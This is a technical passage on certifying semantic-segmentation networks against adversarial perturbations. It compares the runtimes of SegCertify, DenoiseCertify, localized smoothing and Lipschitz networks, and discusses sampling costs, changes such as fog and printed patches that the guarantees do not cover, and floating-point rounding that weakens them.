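| Method and network | Image size | Graphics card | Noisy copies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, HRNet | 1024 by 2048 | RTX 2080 Ti | none | 0.52 s |
| SegCertify, HRNet | 1024 by 2048 | RTX 2080 Ti | 110 | 93 s |
| DenoiseCertify, HRNet | 1024 by 2048 | not given | 110 | 131 s |
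| Localized smoothing, DeepLabV3 | not given | not given | 153,600 | 1,204 s |
| SegCertify, DeepLabV3 | 1024 by 1024 | A100 | 120 | 63 s |
| Lipschitz network, DeepLabV3 | 1024 by 1024 | A100 | none | about 0.1 s |

The top two rows are directly comparable, and so are the bottom two. SegCertify took 178 times as long as an ordinary prediction with the same network and hardware. It spent about 30 of its 93 seconds computing p-values and nearly all the rest running the network. Fischer and colleagues did not optimise their code, and the p-value computation looks easy to speed up. With 100 copies, a pixel can have only 101 different counts of matching votes, so the program could calculate 101 p-values once and look them up for all two million pixels.

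Massena and colleagues report that their Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify. But increasing the number of copies from 60 to 120 added only about three seconds to SegCertify's time, which suggests that most of the 63 seconds was fixed overhead, probably from computing the p-values. Without that overhead, SegCertify might take about seven seconds. The Lipschitz network would still be around 70 times faster, and it would remain the only method in the table that can certify an image in less than a second.

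The running time added by the denoiser is less certain. Laousy and colleagues compare their 131.42 seconds with 92.69 seconds for SegCertify, which is exactly the average of the three times that Fischer and colleagues had published for full-size images. They may have reused those times instead of measuring SegCertify again, and they don't name their own hardware. If they reused the times but had a faster graphics card, the denoiser would add more than 39 seconds on equal hardware. They also give the time only for HRNet, although their best results came from the much larger ViT-Adapter.

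If the 39-second figure is right, each call to the diffusion model takes about 0.35 seconds. Denoising a full-size Cityscapes image in 32 tiles, instead of shrinking it, would then take about 20 minutes. Multi-step denoising at σ = 1.0, with 258 calls per copy, would take almost three hours.

The figure for localized smoothing, which uses a different pattern of noise for each part of the image, is the hardest to compare because Massena and colleagues quote it without the hardware or the image size. It works out to about 128 noisy copies per second, while SegCertify processed fewer than two per second on the RTX 2080 Ti. The image size or the hardware must have been very different, so the table doesn't show that localized smoothing is only 13 times slower than SegCertify.

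A user of a classifier can certify a few images in advance and use a faster procedure for everyday predictions. Cohen and colleagues' version of this faster procedure took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet photograph with 100 copies. SegCertify has no separate prediction procedure, because it needs the same threshold test to decide which pixels to label. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.3 kilometres in the 93 seconds SegCertify takes, so the published version is far too slow for driving. A wait of one or two minutes would matter much less for a medical scan that a doctor reads later.

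### Can sampling be made cheaper?

The statistical test requires a minimum number of copies. For a full-size Cityscapes image at τ = 0.75, SegCertify needs at least 75, and accepting up to one false certificate per thousand pixels would lower that minimum only to 49. Raising τ to 0.90 for a larger radius took 300 copies and 205 seconds.

Stopping early is also less useful than in classification. An image classifier can stop once the vote is clear. In segmentation, every run of the network produces a vote for every pixel, so ending the count for easy pixels saves almost no computation while difficult ones still need more copies.

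Recent methods for classifiers, such as the 2025 method by Lei and colleagues, instead reduce the computation for each noisy copy by doing without a separate denoiser. The saving would be smaller in segmentation. If the published times are comparable, removing the denoiser from DenoiseCertify would save only 39 of its 131 seconds, because running the segmentation network and computing the p-values take most of the time.

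Reducing the input scale doesn't save much either. Running HRNet at half scale lowered SegCertify's time from 93 to 76 seconds.

### Changes outside the guarantee

Many ordinary changes to a scene are much larger than any certified radius. If a camera movement shifts one vertical edge sideways by a single pixel, and the edge runs the full height of the image with a contrast of 0.5, the perturbation has a norm of 28, more than 160 times SegCertify's usual radius. Fog, rain and nightfall change nearly every pixel. SegCertify can certify a foggy image, but the guarantee covers small changes to that image, not the change from clear weather to fog.

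Fischer and colleagues point out that SegCertify can use other kinds of random change, such as the rotations they tested on point clouds. This works for changes that a few numbers can describe, like an angle, but a snowstorm seems hard to describe that way.

Printed patches are also outside the guarantee and need a separate defence, such as the masking method of Yatsura and colleagues.

A certificate doesn't protect against mistakes that the model makes without an attack. SegCertify's certified accuracy of 88% is an average over 100 Cityscapes test images, so it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in a different city or with a different camera.

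### Rounding errors in the guarantee

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not fully apply to the program. Suppose a computer could generate noise only in steps of 0.01. A pixel with a value of 0.300 would then have noisy values such as 0.520 or 0.170, while an attacked pixel with a value of 0.304 would have values such as 0.524 or 0.174. The noise is supposed to hide such a small change, but a base model could detect it every time from the third decimal place. The model could then give all its votes to one class for the original image and to another for the attacked one.

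Real computers round in much finer steps, but the same problem exists in principle. The practical risk is probably small, because an ordinary segmentation network is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its input. But the theorem is supposed to hold for every base model, and it doesn't when numbers are rounded.

One solution is to use whole grey levels for both the image and the noise. The computer can then add them exactly, which gives the same result as adding ideal Gaussian noise and then rounding. The rounding counts as part of the base model, so the theorem applies again, as long as the program draws each noise level with the right probability.

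Rounding errors can also make the radius from a Lipschitz certificate too large. Rounding the weights can make a layer amplify changes by slightly more than the limit of 1, and rounding can affect the computed margin between two classes. A strict certificate would need to bound these errors and reduce the radius accordingly.
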